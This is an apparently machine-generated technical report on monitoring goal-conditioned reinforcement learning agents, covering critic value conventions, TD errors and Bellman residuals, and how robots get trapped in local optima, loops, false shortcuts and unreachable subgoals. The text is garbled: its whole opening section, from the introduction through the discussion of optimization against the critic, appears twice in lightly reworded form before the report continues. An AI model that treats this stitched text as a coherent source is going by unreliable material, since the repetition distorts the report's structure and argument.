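# Run-time monitoring of goal-reaching agents: checking learned goal values against realized progress and Bellman residuals

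## Goal-reaching agents, their critics and what it means to exploit one

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to reach many different goals and receives the current goal as an input. Researchers use it for robots that navigate buildings, push objects across a table or walk through simulated mazes. Such an agent usually has one network that chooses actions and another, the critic, that predicts how well or how soon the agent will reach the goal. The agent learns its behaviour from those predictions, and in many designs it also uses them to choose actions while it runs. If the predictions are wrong, the agent can settle in a place that the critic wrongly predicts is close to the goal. Run-time monitoring means comparing the predictions with what happens as the agent acts, early enough to stop it, replan or call a person.

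The example throughout is a small wheeled robot that moves through a maze one cell per step. Its state s is the information it has about its position and surroundings, and its goal g is another cell. The policy π takes s and g and returns an action. The goal-conditioned critic takes the same pair and returns a number V(s, g). Alternatively, it can also take an action a and return Q(s, a, g), a rating of that action for that goal.

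A policy and its critic can fail separately. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) took a trained agent that reached distant goals in a giant simulated maze in 1.4% of attempts. Without changing either network, they used the critic's distance estimates to plan a chain of nearby subgoals and gave these to the policy one at a time, which raised the success rate to 78.6%. So a policy can fail to reach a distant goal even when its critic is accurate enough over short distances to plan the route. The monitoring problem is the reverse case, where the critic's values look fine but the robot is making no progress toward its goal.

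### What the critic's number means

Interpreting a critic's output requires knowing which reward the training used. Three reward conventions are common, and they differ in whether one can calculate the time to the goal from the critic's output.

The simplest reward scheme gives −1 for every step, applies no discount and ends the episode on arrival. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) used it for navigation through simulated houses. The value is then minus the number of steps remaining, so a robot 10 steps from its goal has value −10, and the predicted time-to-goal is −V. An unreachable goal has a true value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. The paper's critic therefore predicts a distribution over bins (0 steps away, 1 step away and so on), with a last bin for every distance of N steps or more. Anyone who monitors such a critic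 should know N, because a predicted distance that stays at the maximum may only mean that the goal is far away, not that it is unreachable.

Many systems keep the reward of −1 per step and add a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value of a trip of T steps is then V = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and Opryshko and colleagues give the formula for recovering the number of steps, T = ln(1 + (1 − γ)V)/ln γ. Without this conversion, the value is easy to misread. With γ = 0.99, a robot 100 steps away has value −63.4, and reading that as 63 steps understates the trip by more than a third.

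In the second convention, the robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, again with a discount. If the world is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, then V = γ^T and T = ln V / ln γ. Because of the logarithm, an error in V changes the decoded time more when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in V moves the decoded time by about one step when the goal is 10 steps away, and by about 20 steps when it is 300 away.

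Randomness makes the decoded time even less reliable. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) writes the general value as the expectation of γ^T, with runs that never arrive contributing zero. Its example, moved into our maze, is a teleporter that leaves the robot one step from the goal half the time and ten steps from it otherwise. The whole trip then takes 2 or 11 steps, and the correct value is 0.938, which decodes to 6.4 steps, close to the average of 6.5. If the second exit is instead a sealed room, the correct value drops to 0.49, which decodes to 71 steps, even though half the runs take 2 steps and the other half never end. A time decoded this way mixes how long the trip takes with how likely it is to succeed.

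In the third convention, the critic predicts the probability of success, perhaps within a deadline, but not when the robot will arrive. A value of 0.9 can describe a robot five steps from the goal or fifty. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) uses a related critic that predicts how close the agent will be to the goal after a set number of steps, which also doesn't give an arrival time. A critic defined as a probability can still depend on time, however. *ViSA* (2026) defines its critic as a discounted probability of being at the goal, summed over all future steps, so the value depends on when the robot arrives and how long it stays.

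The table gives the value for a robot that is certain to arrive, with γ = 0.99 where a discount applies.

| Convention | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | Goal unreachable | Predicted time-to-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, no discount | −10 | −100 | minus infinity | −V |
| −1 per step, discounted | −9.6 | −63.4 | −100 | ln(1 + (1 − γ)V) / ln γ |
| 1 on arrival, discounted | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 | ln V / ln γ |
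| Probability of success | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Most such critics learn through hindsight relabelling, which *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced because a robot that rarely succeeds has almost no successes to learn from. The method takes a recorded run and treats a state the robot reached as if it had been the goal. If the robot set out for the north-east corner but ended at the south door, the run becomes an example of reaching the south door and of how many steps that took.

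### The Bellman equation and three kinds of error

A correct critic obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state where that step leads, averaged over the policy's choices and over chance. In symbols, with r for the reward and s′ for the next state,

V^π(s, g) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′, g) ].

The superscript marks the true value for policy π, and V without it is the critic's estimate. For the robot that counts steps, the rule is that the expected number of steps from the current cell is one more than the expected number from the next cell. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the value at the goal is 1 and every other value is γ times the average value of the next state. Much of critic training is adjusting the network until the two sides of the equation match on recorded transitions.

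"Error" can refer to three different quantities here, and a monitor's designer has to distinguish them. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines all three.

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, belongs to one observed transition:

δ = V(s, g) − [ r + γ V(s′, g) ].

Suppose the critic predicts 7 steps to the goal from the robot's cell and, after the robot moves, 9 steps from the next cell. Then δ = −7 − (−1 − 9) = 3, because the estimated length of the whole trip has grown from 7 steps to 10, counting the one just taken. With this sign convention, a positive TD error means that the earlier estimate was too optimistic, judged by the later one. Most textbooks and *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) subtract in the opposite order, so it helps to check the sign before copying a threshold from another source.

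The Bellman residual is the average TD error at a state over everything that could happen next. At the teleporter's entrance, a perfect step-counting critic predicts 6.5 steps. The TD error is −4.5 if the robot comes out one step from the goal and +4.5 if it comes out ten steps away. Both errors are large even though the critic is correct, but the Bellman residual, their average, is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the TD error and the Bellman residual are equal when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

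The quantity of interest is value error, the critic's estimate minus the true value for the policy being run. Critics often learn the value of the best possible policy, but the robot may be slower. If the shortest route through a maze takes 40 steps and the robot takes 60, a critic that outputs −40 is exactly right for the best policy but has a value error of 20 for this robot.

Gershman shows that, for a fixed critic, the expected discounted sum of TD errors from a state onwards equals the difference between the true value and the critic's estimate at that state. For example, without discounting, if the critic predicts 7 steps at the start, the robot arrives after 10, and the critic correctly outputs 0 at the goal, the TD errors along the way add up to 3. This result gives reason to expect that a single run contains evidence about the critic. However, it applies only to the complete sum,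 so the value error at a state can be large even when the residual there is near zero.

### Why optimization finds the critic's mistakes

For example, the robot might be at a junction with four actions, each of which needs 10 steps to reach the goal. The critic's errors are −3, 0, +1 and +2 steps, so its predictions are 7, 10, 11 and 12. The errors average zero, but because the true distances are equal, they alone determine which action the robot chooses. It takes the action with the shortest prediction, 7, which is three steps too short.

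van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this happens whatever the source of the errors. Take m actions with equal true values and estimates whose errors cancel out but are not all zero, and let C be the mean squared error. The best-rated action is then overrated by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the junction C is 3.5 and m is 4, so the guaranteed minimum is 1.08 steps, and the actual figure is 3. More choice typically makes it worse. If errors fall evenly at random between −3 and +3 steps, the best-rated of four actions is overrated by 1.8 steps on average, and the best-rated of twenty by 2.7.

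So far the robot has lost nothing, since every action takes 10 steps anyway. But if the action rated 7 led into a dead end and actually needed 16 steps, the robot would still pick it. This is critic exploitation, meaning behaviour chosen because the critic wrongly rates it highly, so that the predicted value rises but the goal gets no nearer. The term doesn't imply intent. It also doesn't cover a critic that is three steps too optimistic about every action, because that error leaves their order, and so the robot's choice, unchanged. The harm comes from errors that differ between actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, in the Atari games where a standard learner's overestimates grew most extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

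Underestimates usually go unnoticed, because the robot does not take an action that the critic wrongly rates as poor. At worst, it takes a detour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast for training, where underestimates may slow improvement while overestimates can drive a policy toward "illusory high-value actions". The states a monitor sees are therefore a biased sample, with more overestimates than the critic's average accuracy would suggest, so a low error on held-out data is only weak evidence that the critic is accurate on those states.

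The amount of harm depends on how hard the agent optimizes. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot manipulation policy drew N candidate actions and executed the one its critic rated best. As N grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen action over the average candidate kept rising, while the actual success rate collapsed. The same critic gave useful guidance when the method only nudged the policy's own actions, because the nudged actions stayed near behaviour the critic had data on. I find this the most instructive result of the group because it holds the critic fixed and varies only the search.

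## Goal-reaching agents, their critics and what it means to exploit one

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a single agent to reach many different goals, each given to it as an input. Researchers use it for robots that navigate buildings, push objects across a table or walk through simulated mazes. Besides the network that chooses actions, the agent usually has a critic, a second network that predicts how well or how soon the agent will reach the goal. The agent learns its behaviour from these predictions, and in many designs it also uses them to guide its actions while it runs. If the predictions are wrong, the agent can settle in a place that only looks close to the goal. Run-time monitoring compares the predictions with what happens as the agent acts, early enough to stop the agent, replan or call a person.

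This report uses the example of a small wheeled robot that moves through a maze one cell per step. Its state s is its position and surroundings as measured by its sensors, and its goal g is another cell. The policy π takes s and g and returns an action. The goal-conditioned critic takes s and g and returns a number V(s, g), or also takes an action a and returns Q(s, a, g), a rating of that action for that goal.

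An agent's policy and critic can fail separately. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) took a trained agent that reached distant goals in a giant simulated maze in 1.4% of attempts. Without changing either network, they used the critic's distance estimates to plan a chain of nearby subgoals and gave these to the policy one at a time, which raised the success rate to 78.6%. So a policy can fail to reach distant goals even when its critic is accurate enough over short distances to plan the route. A run-time monitor has to catch the opposite case, in which the critic's estimates look fine but the robot is making no progress.

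### What the critic's number means

We can't interpret a critic's output without knowing which reward it was trained on. Three reward conventions are common, and only some of them produce values that we can read as a time to the goal.

The simplest reward scheme gives −1 for every step, applies no discount and ends the episode on arrival. The value is then minus the number of steps remaining, so a robot 10 steps from its goal has value −10, and the predicted time-to-goal is −V. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) used this scheme for navigation through simulated houses. An unreachable goal has a true value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore had the critic predict a distribution over bins (0 steps away, 1 step away and so on), with a last bin for every distance of N steps or more. Anyone who monitors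 such a critic should know N, because a prediction in the last bin may mean only that the goal is far away, not that it is unreachable.

Many systems keep the reward of −1 per step and add a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The value V of a trip of T steps is then −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and Opryshko and colleagues give the formula for recovering the number of steps from it, T = ln(1 + (1 − γ)V) / ln γ. With γ = 0.99, a robot 100 steps from its goal has a value of −63.4, which is easy to misread as 63 steps, an underestimate of more than a third.

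In the second convention, the robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, and the reward is again discounted. If the world is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, then V = γ^T and T = ln V / ln γ. Because of the logarithm, the same error in V changes the decoded time more when the goal is farther away. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in V moves the decoded time by about one step when the goal is 10 steps away, and by about 20 steps when it is 300 away.

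Decoding a value into a number of steps is even less reliable when outcomes are random. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) writes the general value as the expectation of γ^T, with runs that never arrive contributing zero. Its example, adapted here to the robot's maze, is a teleporter that leaves the robot one step from the goal half the time and ten steps from it otherwise. The whole trip then takes 2 or 11 steps, and the correct value is 0.938, which decodes to 6.4 steps, close to the average of 6.5. If the second exit is instead a sealed room, the correct value drops to 0.49, which decodes to 71 steps, even though half the runs take 2 steps and the other half never end. The decoded time therefore mixes how long the trip takes with how likely it is to succeed.

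Under the third convention, the critic predicts the probability of success, perhaps within a deadline, but not the arrival time. A value of 0.9 can describe a robot five steps from the goal or fifty. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) uses a related critic that predicts how close the agent will be to the goal after a set number of steps, which also does not indicate arrival time. Some critics defined as probabilities do depend on arrival time, however. *ViSA* (2026) defines its critic as a discounted probability of being at the goal, summed over all future steps, so the value depends on both when the robot arrives and how long it stays.

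The table gives the value for a robot that is certain to arrive, with γ = 0.99 where a discount applies.

| Convention | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | Goal unreachable | Predicted time-to-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, no discount | −10 | −100 | minus infinity | −V |
| −1 per step, discounted | −9.6 | −63.4 | −100 | ln(1 + (1 − γ)V) / ln γ |
| 1 on arrival, discounted | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 | ln V / ln γ |
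| Probability of success | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Such critics usually learn through hindsight relabelling. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced this method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) because a robot that rarely succeeds has almost no successes to learn from. The method replays a recorded run as if some state the robot reached had been its goal. For example, if the robot set out for the north-east corner but ended at the south door, the run becomes an example of reaching the south door and of how many steps that took.

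### The Bellman equation and three kinds of error

A correct critic obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state where that step leads, averaged over the policy's choices and over chance. In symbols, with r for the reward and s′ for the next state,

V^π(s, g) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′, g) ].

V^π is the true value for policy π, and V is the critic's estimate. For a critic that counts steps, the equation means that the expected number of steps from the current cell is one more than the expected number from the next cell. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the value at the goal is 1 and every other value is γ times the average value of what comes next. Much of critic training is adjusting the network until the two sides of the equation agree on recorded transitions.

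A monitor's designer has to distinguish three quantities that are all called "error". *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) defines all three.

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, belongs to one observed transition:

δ = V(s, g) − [ r + γ V(s′, g) ].

Suppose the critic counts steps and predicts 7 from the robot's cell, then 9 from the next cell after the robot moves. Then δ = −7 − (−1 − 9) = 3, because the estimated length of the whole trip has risen from 7 steps to 10. With this sign convention, a positive TD error means that the earlier estimate was too optimistic compared with the later one. Most textbooks, and *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), subtract in the opposite order, so it is worth checking the sign before copying a threshold.

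The Bellman residual is the average TD error at a state over everything that could happen next. The two differ at the teleporter, where a perfect step-counting critic predicts 6.5 steps from the entrance to the goal. If the robot comes out one step from the goal, the TD error is −4.5; if it comes out ten steps away, the TD error is +4.5. Both TD errors are large even though the critic is correct, and their average, the Bellman residual, is zero. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the TD error and the residual are equal when both the world and the policy are deterministic.

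We want to know the value error, which is the critic's estimate minus the true value of the policy being run. Critics often learn the value of the best possible policy instead, and the robot may be slower than that policy. If the shortest route through a maze takes 40 steps and the robot takes 60 because it clips corners and has to back up, a critic that outputs −40 is exactly right for the best policy but has a value error of 20 for this robot.

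For a fixed critic, Gershman shows that the expected discounted sum of TD errors from a state onwards equals the gap between that state's true and estimated values. For example, without a discount, if the critic predicts 7 steps at the start, the robot arrives after 10, and the critic correctly outputs 0 at the goal, then the TD errors along the way add up to 3. This is why we can expect a single run to provide evidence about the critic. However, the result applies only to the complete sum, so the value error at a state can be large even when the residual there is near zero.

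### Why optimization finds the critic's mistakes

Suppose the robot is at a junction with four actions, each of which needs 10 steps to reach the goal. The critic predicts 7, 10, 11 and 12 steps, so its errors are −3, 0, +1 and +2, which average to zero. The robot takes the action with the shortest prediction. Since the true distances are equal, the critic's errors alone determine this choice, and the prediction for the chosen action is three steps too low.

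van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this happens whatever the source of the errors. Take m actions with equal true values and estimates whose errors cancel out but are not all zero, and let C be the mean squared error. The best-rated action is then overrated by at least √(C/(m − 1)). At the junction C is 3.5 and m is 4, so the guaranteed minimum is 1.08 steps, and the actual figure is 3. More choice typically makes it worse. If errors fall independently and evenly between −3 and +3 steps, the best-rated of four actions is overrated by 1.8 steps on average, and the best-rated of twenty by 2.7.

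So far the robot has lost nothing, because the goal is 10 steps away whichever action it picks. If the action rated 7 instead led into a dead end and truly needed 16 steps, the robot would still pick it. This is critic exploitation, meaning behaviour chosen because the critic wrongly rates it highly, so that the predicted value rises while the goal gets no nearer. The term doesn't imply intent. The harm comes from uneven errors, since a critic that is three steps too optimistic about every action leaves their order, and so the robot's choice, unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that in the Atari games where a standard learner's overestimates grew most extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

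If the critic instead wrongly rates a good action as poor, the robot does not take it, so the error mostly goes unseen and usually results only in a detour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast for training, where underestimates may slow improvement while overestimates can drive a policy toward "illusory high-value actions". The states that a robot visits are therefore a biased sample, with more overestimates than the critic's average accuracy would suggest, and a low error on held-out data is weak evidence that the critic is accurate in those states.

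A critic's errors do more harm the harder the agent optimizes against it. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a robot manipulation policy drew N candidate actions and executed the one its critic rated best. As N grew, the predicted advantage of the chosen action over the average candidate rose steadily, but the actual success rate collapsed because the wider search found actions that the critic overrated. The same critic usefully guided methods that made only small changes to the policy's own actions, because the changed actions stayed near behaviour covered by the critic's data.

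*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) bounds how far a policy optimized against an imperfect critic can stray from the one a true critic would produce. If the critic is wrong by at most ε for any action, and the policy favours highly rated actions with strength β, the bound grows exponentially in β times ε. This is a worst case, and a real policy may stray much less, but it explains why even a small critic error can matter when the optimization is strong. Lowering β tightens the bound, but the policy then gains little even from an accurate critic.

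The critic's inputs also matter. *OGPO* (2026) trained a robot policy in four combinations, giving the policy and the critic either camera images or the simulator's exact state, which a robot outside a simulator seldom has. Training worked whenever the critic had the exact state, even if the policy had only images, and failed whenever the critic had images. The paper hypothesizes that a critic learns less accurately from images and so leaves more errors for the policy to exploit.

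Optimization against the critic can happen both during training and at run time. In training, the designer adjusts the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly, and the policy keeps any faulty behavior this produces even if the critic is never used again. At run time, the agent may also use the critic to rank actions or search for routes. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that a route search will exploit any pair of distant states that the critic wrongly predicts to be close. A monitor has to handle both cases, and a robot stuck in a dead end looks the same in either.

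### What is available while the robot runs

At run time both networks are frozen. The monitor can use a single trajectory, which consists of the states visited so far, the actions taken and the number of steps elapsed. It can also re-evaluate the critic at any of those states for the same goal, which takes one pass through the network. The true distance to the goal is usually unavailable. In the maze benchmark that Opryshko and colleagues used, the success check measures the distance between the agent and its goal, but it runs only during scoring, and their planner never has access to it.

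A monitor can compute the TD error at every step, but it can only estimate the Bellman residual, because it observes only the teleporter exit that the robot takes. It cannot measure value error during the run, since that requires the true value function. Fujimoto and colleagues call value error "often unmeasurable" even in research. Run-time monitoring therefore tries to infer value error from the TD error.

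This report is about whether a critic is wrong about the goal it received, which is separate from whether anyone should have given it that goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) describes a robot arm that moved a cube to its target while the predicted distance to the goal stayed near its maximum throughout. The goal was a complete snapshot of the scene, including the arm's posture, the gripper and all velocities, and the arm never matched those. The robot therefore had not reached the goal as specified, and the high prediction did not prove that the critic was faulty. Conversely, if an operator enters the wrong cell as the goal for a maze robot, an accurate critic's predicted distance will fall smoothly to zero as the robot drives to the wrong room.

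## How a learned critic misleads a goal-reaching agent

A wrong critic can make a robot stop, circle, head for a wall or a place that doesn't exist, or reach the goal in a way that ends in a fall. In most of these cases, the predicted time-to-goal eventually stops decreasing, which a monitor can detect. The exception is when the robot reaches its goal and then falls, because the predicted time can decrease normally until the fall.

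### Local optima in the value landscape

The simplest trap is a cell that the critic rates above every cell the robot can move to next. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, gave it a precise definition. They call a state s* a T-local optimum for a goal g if

max over all states s′ of V(s′, g) > V(s*, g) > max over next states s′ ≠ s* of V(s′, g).

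T maps a set of states to all the states the robot can reach from it in one step. The left-hand inequality requires a higher value somewhere else, so the goal doesn't count if the critic rates it highest. The right-hand inequality requires every other next state to have a lower value. A state's neighbours are the states the robot can move to in one step, so two cells on either side of a wall are not neighbours, even if they are adjacent on the map.

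The depth of a T-local optimum s* measures how hard it is to leave. It is the smallest k for which some state k + 1 steps away has a higher value than s*. Suppose the critic predicts 6 steps to the goal from a corner of the maze, and the only way out leads through cells with predictions of 7, 8, 8, 7 and then 5. The first cell with a lower prediction than the corner is five steps away, so the corner has depth 4. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays in the corner, but a planner can find the way out if it looks more than four steps ahead.

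A correct critic has no such points, as Bagatella and Martius prove for the optimal value function with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ. The robot earns no reward in any state other than the goal, so by the Bellman equation the value of such a state is γ times the expected value after the best action. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the state's value is at most γ times the highest value among the next states. If the goal can be reached, the state's value is positive. Since γ is below 1, the highest next value must then be strictly greater than the state's own value, and the right-hand inequality fails. If the goal is out of reach, the state and all its next states have value 0, and the inequality fails again.

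The argument also works for a suboptimal policy, because the true value of any fixed policy is γ times an average of the next states' values. A T-local optimum is therefore a sign of value error even when the robot is slower than it could be. In steps, the bound means that every state with a route to the goal must have a next state whose predicted time to the goal is at least one step shorter. A flat region also breaks this rule, although it doesn't meet the strict definition of a T-local optimum.

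Proving that a state is a T-local optimum would require evaluating the critic at every possible next state, and a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many. Bagatella and Martius use samples instead. They draw random states from the recorded data and check whether the critic gives any of them a higher value than the candidate state. They then draw random actions, predict the next state for each with a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and evaluate the critic at those states. If the candidate's value is lower than that of the best sampled state but higher than those of all the predicted next states, they count it as a likely T-local optimum. The test is noisy because it mistakes an ordinary state for a T-local optimum whenever the sample misses the few actions that lead to a higher-valued state. It also needs a dynamics model, which many goal-reaching agents don't have.

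In a 2023 experiment, they applied the test in four simulated environments: a large maze, a kitchen with a jointed robot, a robot arm that pushes an object (fetch_push), and a room where the agent must press buttons in the right order. The data came from about two hours of undirected exploration per environment. In each environment, they trained 30 critics on different resamples of the data and used each critic to steer a planner that searched 15 steps ahead. They then measured the share of states along each run that looked like T-local optima of depth 15 or more, which are too deep for that planner to escape.

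Successful runs tended to contain fewer of these points. Their median share in successful runs was zero in three of the four environments and never exceeded the median in failed runs. The difference was largest in the maze and shrank in fetch_push, where the arm needs only short plans. This is a correlation, and the distributions have long tails. Part of the correlation may arise automatically, because when an agent gets stuck at one bad point, that point is counted repeatedly until time runs out.

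Bagatella and Martius also measured the share of states whose value was no lower than the value 15 steps later, a cruder test that needs no dynamics model. It separated successful from failed runs more clearly than the sampling test did. This is encouraging for run-time monitoring because a monitor can make the same comparison using only the critic and the trajectory. But as they point out, the value can also fail to rise because the planner searches badly, even if the critic is sound.

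As a robot approaches a T-local optimum, its predicted time to the goal falls much as it would on a good run. The predicted time then stalls, meaning that it stops falling while the robot keeps acting. If the critic's value at the local optimum is close to its value at the goal, the stall happens near zero predicted steps. This is a false arrival, a state where the critic's value wrongly indicates that the robot has reached, or almost reached, the goal.

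### Fixed points and loops

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents in simple grids small enough to trace their behavior from every starting cell to every goal, so traps did not have to be estimated by sampling. The main setting was an open 8×8 grid with four possible moves, no randomness and a limit of 16 steps. The greedy agent always made the move that led to the cell with the highest value.

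Once training ends and the goal is fixed, such an agent always takes the same action in the same cell. Drawing an arrow from each cell to the cell the agent enters next gives a functional graph, in which every node has exactly one outgoing arrow. Because the grid is finite, every path along the arrows eventually revisits a cell, so every run ends in one of three ways. The agent reaches the goal, stops at a spurious fixed point (a cell other than the goal whose arrow points to itself), or circles through a loop of cells forever. The cells whose arrows lead to a given end form its basin.

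Local optima cause these endings. In Dash's grids, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A greedy agent at a local optimum beside a wall therefore moves into the wall at every step, because staying put gives it the highest available value. In the open, the agent can't stay put, so it steps to the best neighbouring cell, then steps back unless that cell has a neighbour with a higher value than the local optimum.

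The critic always returns the same predicted time-to-goal for the same cell and goal. If the agent is stuck at a fixed point, the prediction stays constant. If the agent is in a loop, the prediction rises and falls, returning to its starting value after each lap, so half of the loop can look like progress. In a two-cell loop with predictions of 6 and 7, for example, every second step lowers the prediction by one, just as a normal step toward the goal would.

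These traps were hard to predict from training success alone. In the main setting, 20 agents that differed only in random seed reached the goal for 26% to 67% of start–goal pairs, with a mean of 44%. One agent reached cell (3,4) from every start but failed from most starts when the goal was the diagonally adjacent cell (4,3), because most runs got stuck in a loop elsewhere in the grid.

Almost all the agents that failed were trapped, so more time would not have helped them. Among goals with weak local support, a measure explained next, the average basin contained 10.9% of the 64 cells, including the goal itself. Excluding the goal, it contained 9.5% of the remaining 63 cells, which matches the share of starts that reached the goal within the time limit.

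Local goal support is the share of a goal's neighbouring cells from which the agent steps directly into the goal. If it is zero, no run that starts elsewhere can succeed, because the last step must come from a neighbour. Dash also tested whether weaker support predicts low success, defined as reaching the goal from fewer than 25% of starts. In the main setting, flagging goals with support of at most 0.5 caught 92.9% of low-success goals (recall), and 92.1% of the flagged goals were low-success (precision). Those figures imply that about 52% of all goals were low-success, so flagging every goal would have given a precision of about 52%.

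The rule worked reasonably well in the four other settings, which included a different training method, a larger grid and a grid with a narrow passage. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was never below 0.881. Flagging only goals with zero support gave no false alarms but caught just 17.1% of low-success goals in the main setting.

Strong support doesn't ensure success. An agent may be set to step into the goal from all four neighbouring cells, yet get caught in a trap further away on every run before reaching them. Among goals with full support, agents succeeded from 91.5% of starts on average in the main setting, but from only 63.2% in the grid with the narrow passage.

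Dash classified all 7,760 combinations of agent and goal by the shape of their graphs. In 54% of them, at least half of all cells led to a single fixed point or loop other than the goal, and more cells led there than to the goal. The average success rate in this group was 7%. In another 24%, several smaller basins divided the grid. So runs from many starts often end in the same wrong place, which a builder could find in simulation before deployment. But the exact method needs a finite, deterministic world, and a robot with continuous positions and noisy wheels has no list of neighbouring cells to check.

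### False shortcuts

A learned critic can misjudge the distance between two places. Suppose the goal is behind a wall, two cells away in a straight line but 40 steps away by the corridor. A critic that has learned too little about the wall may predict two steps, because the positions on either side of it have almost the same coordinates and a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs.

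The robot's approach then looks normal. From ten cells back, the predicted time falls by one at each step, from 12 to 11 to 10, and the robot's straight-line distance to the goal also shrinks. At the wall, the predicted time stalls at two. This cell is a local optimum because every cell the robot can move to from there has a higher predicted time, but the error was present throughout the approach. A monitor that watches only for a stall cannot detect the error until the robot has reached the wall.

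Route planners make false shortcuts more damaging. Eysenbach and colleagues call a false shortcut between distant states a "wormhole". Their 2019 planner searches for the shortest chain of states from past experience, so it needs a distance for every pair, including many that never occurred together in training. A collection of 1,000 states contains about a million ordered pairs. If the critic badly underestimated the distance for one pair in 10,000, there would be about 100 wormholes, and a single one in the right place can make a false route look shortest.

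With a planner, the robot makes normal progress until it reaches the wormhole, then stalls on that leg of the route. If it replans with the same critic, it will probably get the same route.

The evidence that this happens in practice is partly indirect. Eysenbach and colleagues found that combining several independently trained critics was crucial for planning from camera images, and that it mattered little whether they averaged the predicted distances or took the longest. This is consistent with the idea that separate critics seldom underestimate the distance between the same two states. Bagatella and Martius compared a critic's values in their large maze with exact ones and found large false local maxima along the best route and a "bleeding" of value across the map. Value is probably leaking across the maze's walls, although their comparison doesn't isolate walls as the cause.

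### Targets that the agent cannot reach

Eysenbach and colleagues' planner used only states that the agent had visited, so every waypoint was at least a real place. Many newer planners use a generative model to propose subgoals, and some of those subgoals are impossible. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, divide proposed targets into three categories:

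- G.0 targets are states that the agent can reach from where it is, under some policy and given enough time.
- G.1 targets are not states of the world at all. In a maze, this could be an image with two robots in it, or with none.
- G.2 targets are real states that the agent cannot reach from its current state, although it might have reached them from another.

G.2 targets exist only where some changes are irreversible. Zhao and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and it can never drop either item. Once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword. A door that locks behind the maze robot would have the same effect, because the robot could no longer reach cells on the side it left, which were valid goals before it went through.

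Critics are often wrong about unreachable goals because their training can leave such goals out. If hindsight relabelling takes its goals only from later in the same run, the critic never trains on a goal that the robot failed to reach, so it extrapolates from reachable goals that look similar. After the robot goes through a door that locks behind it, the critic may still predict that the previous room is three steps away, because its training data contains many three-step trips between neighbouring rooms.

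Zhao and colleagues measured how often one planning agent's generator proposed impossible targets in the sword-and-shield game. About 3% of its proposals were G.1 and about 5% were G.2. These rates are low, but a planner that picks the best-rated proposal favours targets whose distance the critic underestimates. Planners that chain several subgoals are at greater risk, because one impossible subgoal can make the whole chain fail. If each subgoal independently had an 8% chance of being impossible, a chain of five would contain at least one impossible subgoal 34% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues added a separate network that learned to reject infeasible targets, the agents made fewer plans with such targets and succeeded more often on new tasks.

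Zhao (2025) writes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents pursuing infeasible subgoals often act erratically. The predicted time to the subgoal may fall until the agent reaches the nearest place that resembles it, then level off or fluctuate. Many planners give up on a subgoal after a set number of steps and choose another. The predicted time then jumps because the subgoal has changed, and a lower value looks like progress. A monitor should therefore compare predictions only while the subgoal stays the same, and also track the predicted time to the final goal.

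When a critic has learned that a target is impossible to reach, its predicted time instead stalls at or near the maximum it can represent, and this prediction is correct.

### Overestimates from runs that end in failure

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that often reach their goal and then fall over or hit something, whereas the other failures in this section involve a robot that doesn't reach its goal. The paper traces the problem to contrastive critics, which learn to distinguish the states that followed an action in a recorded run from states taken from other runs. Such a critic's score for a goal reflects how likely the robot is to be there in the future, with later times counting for less.

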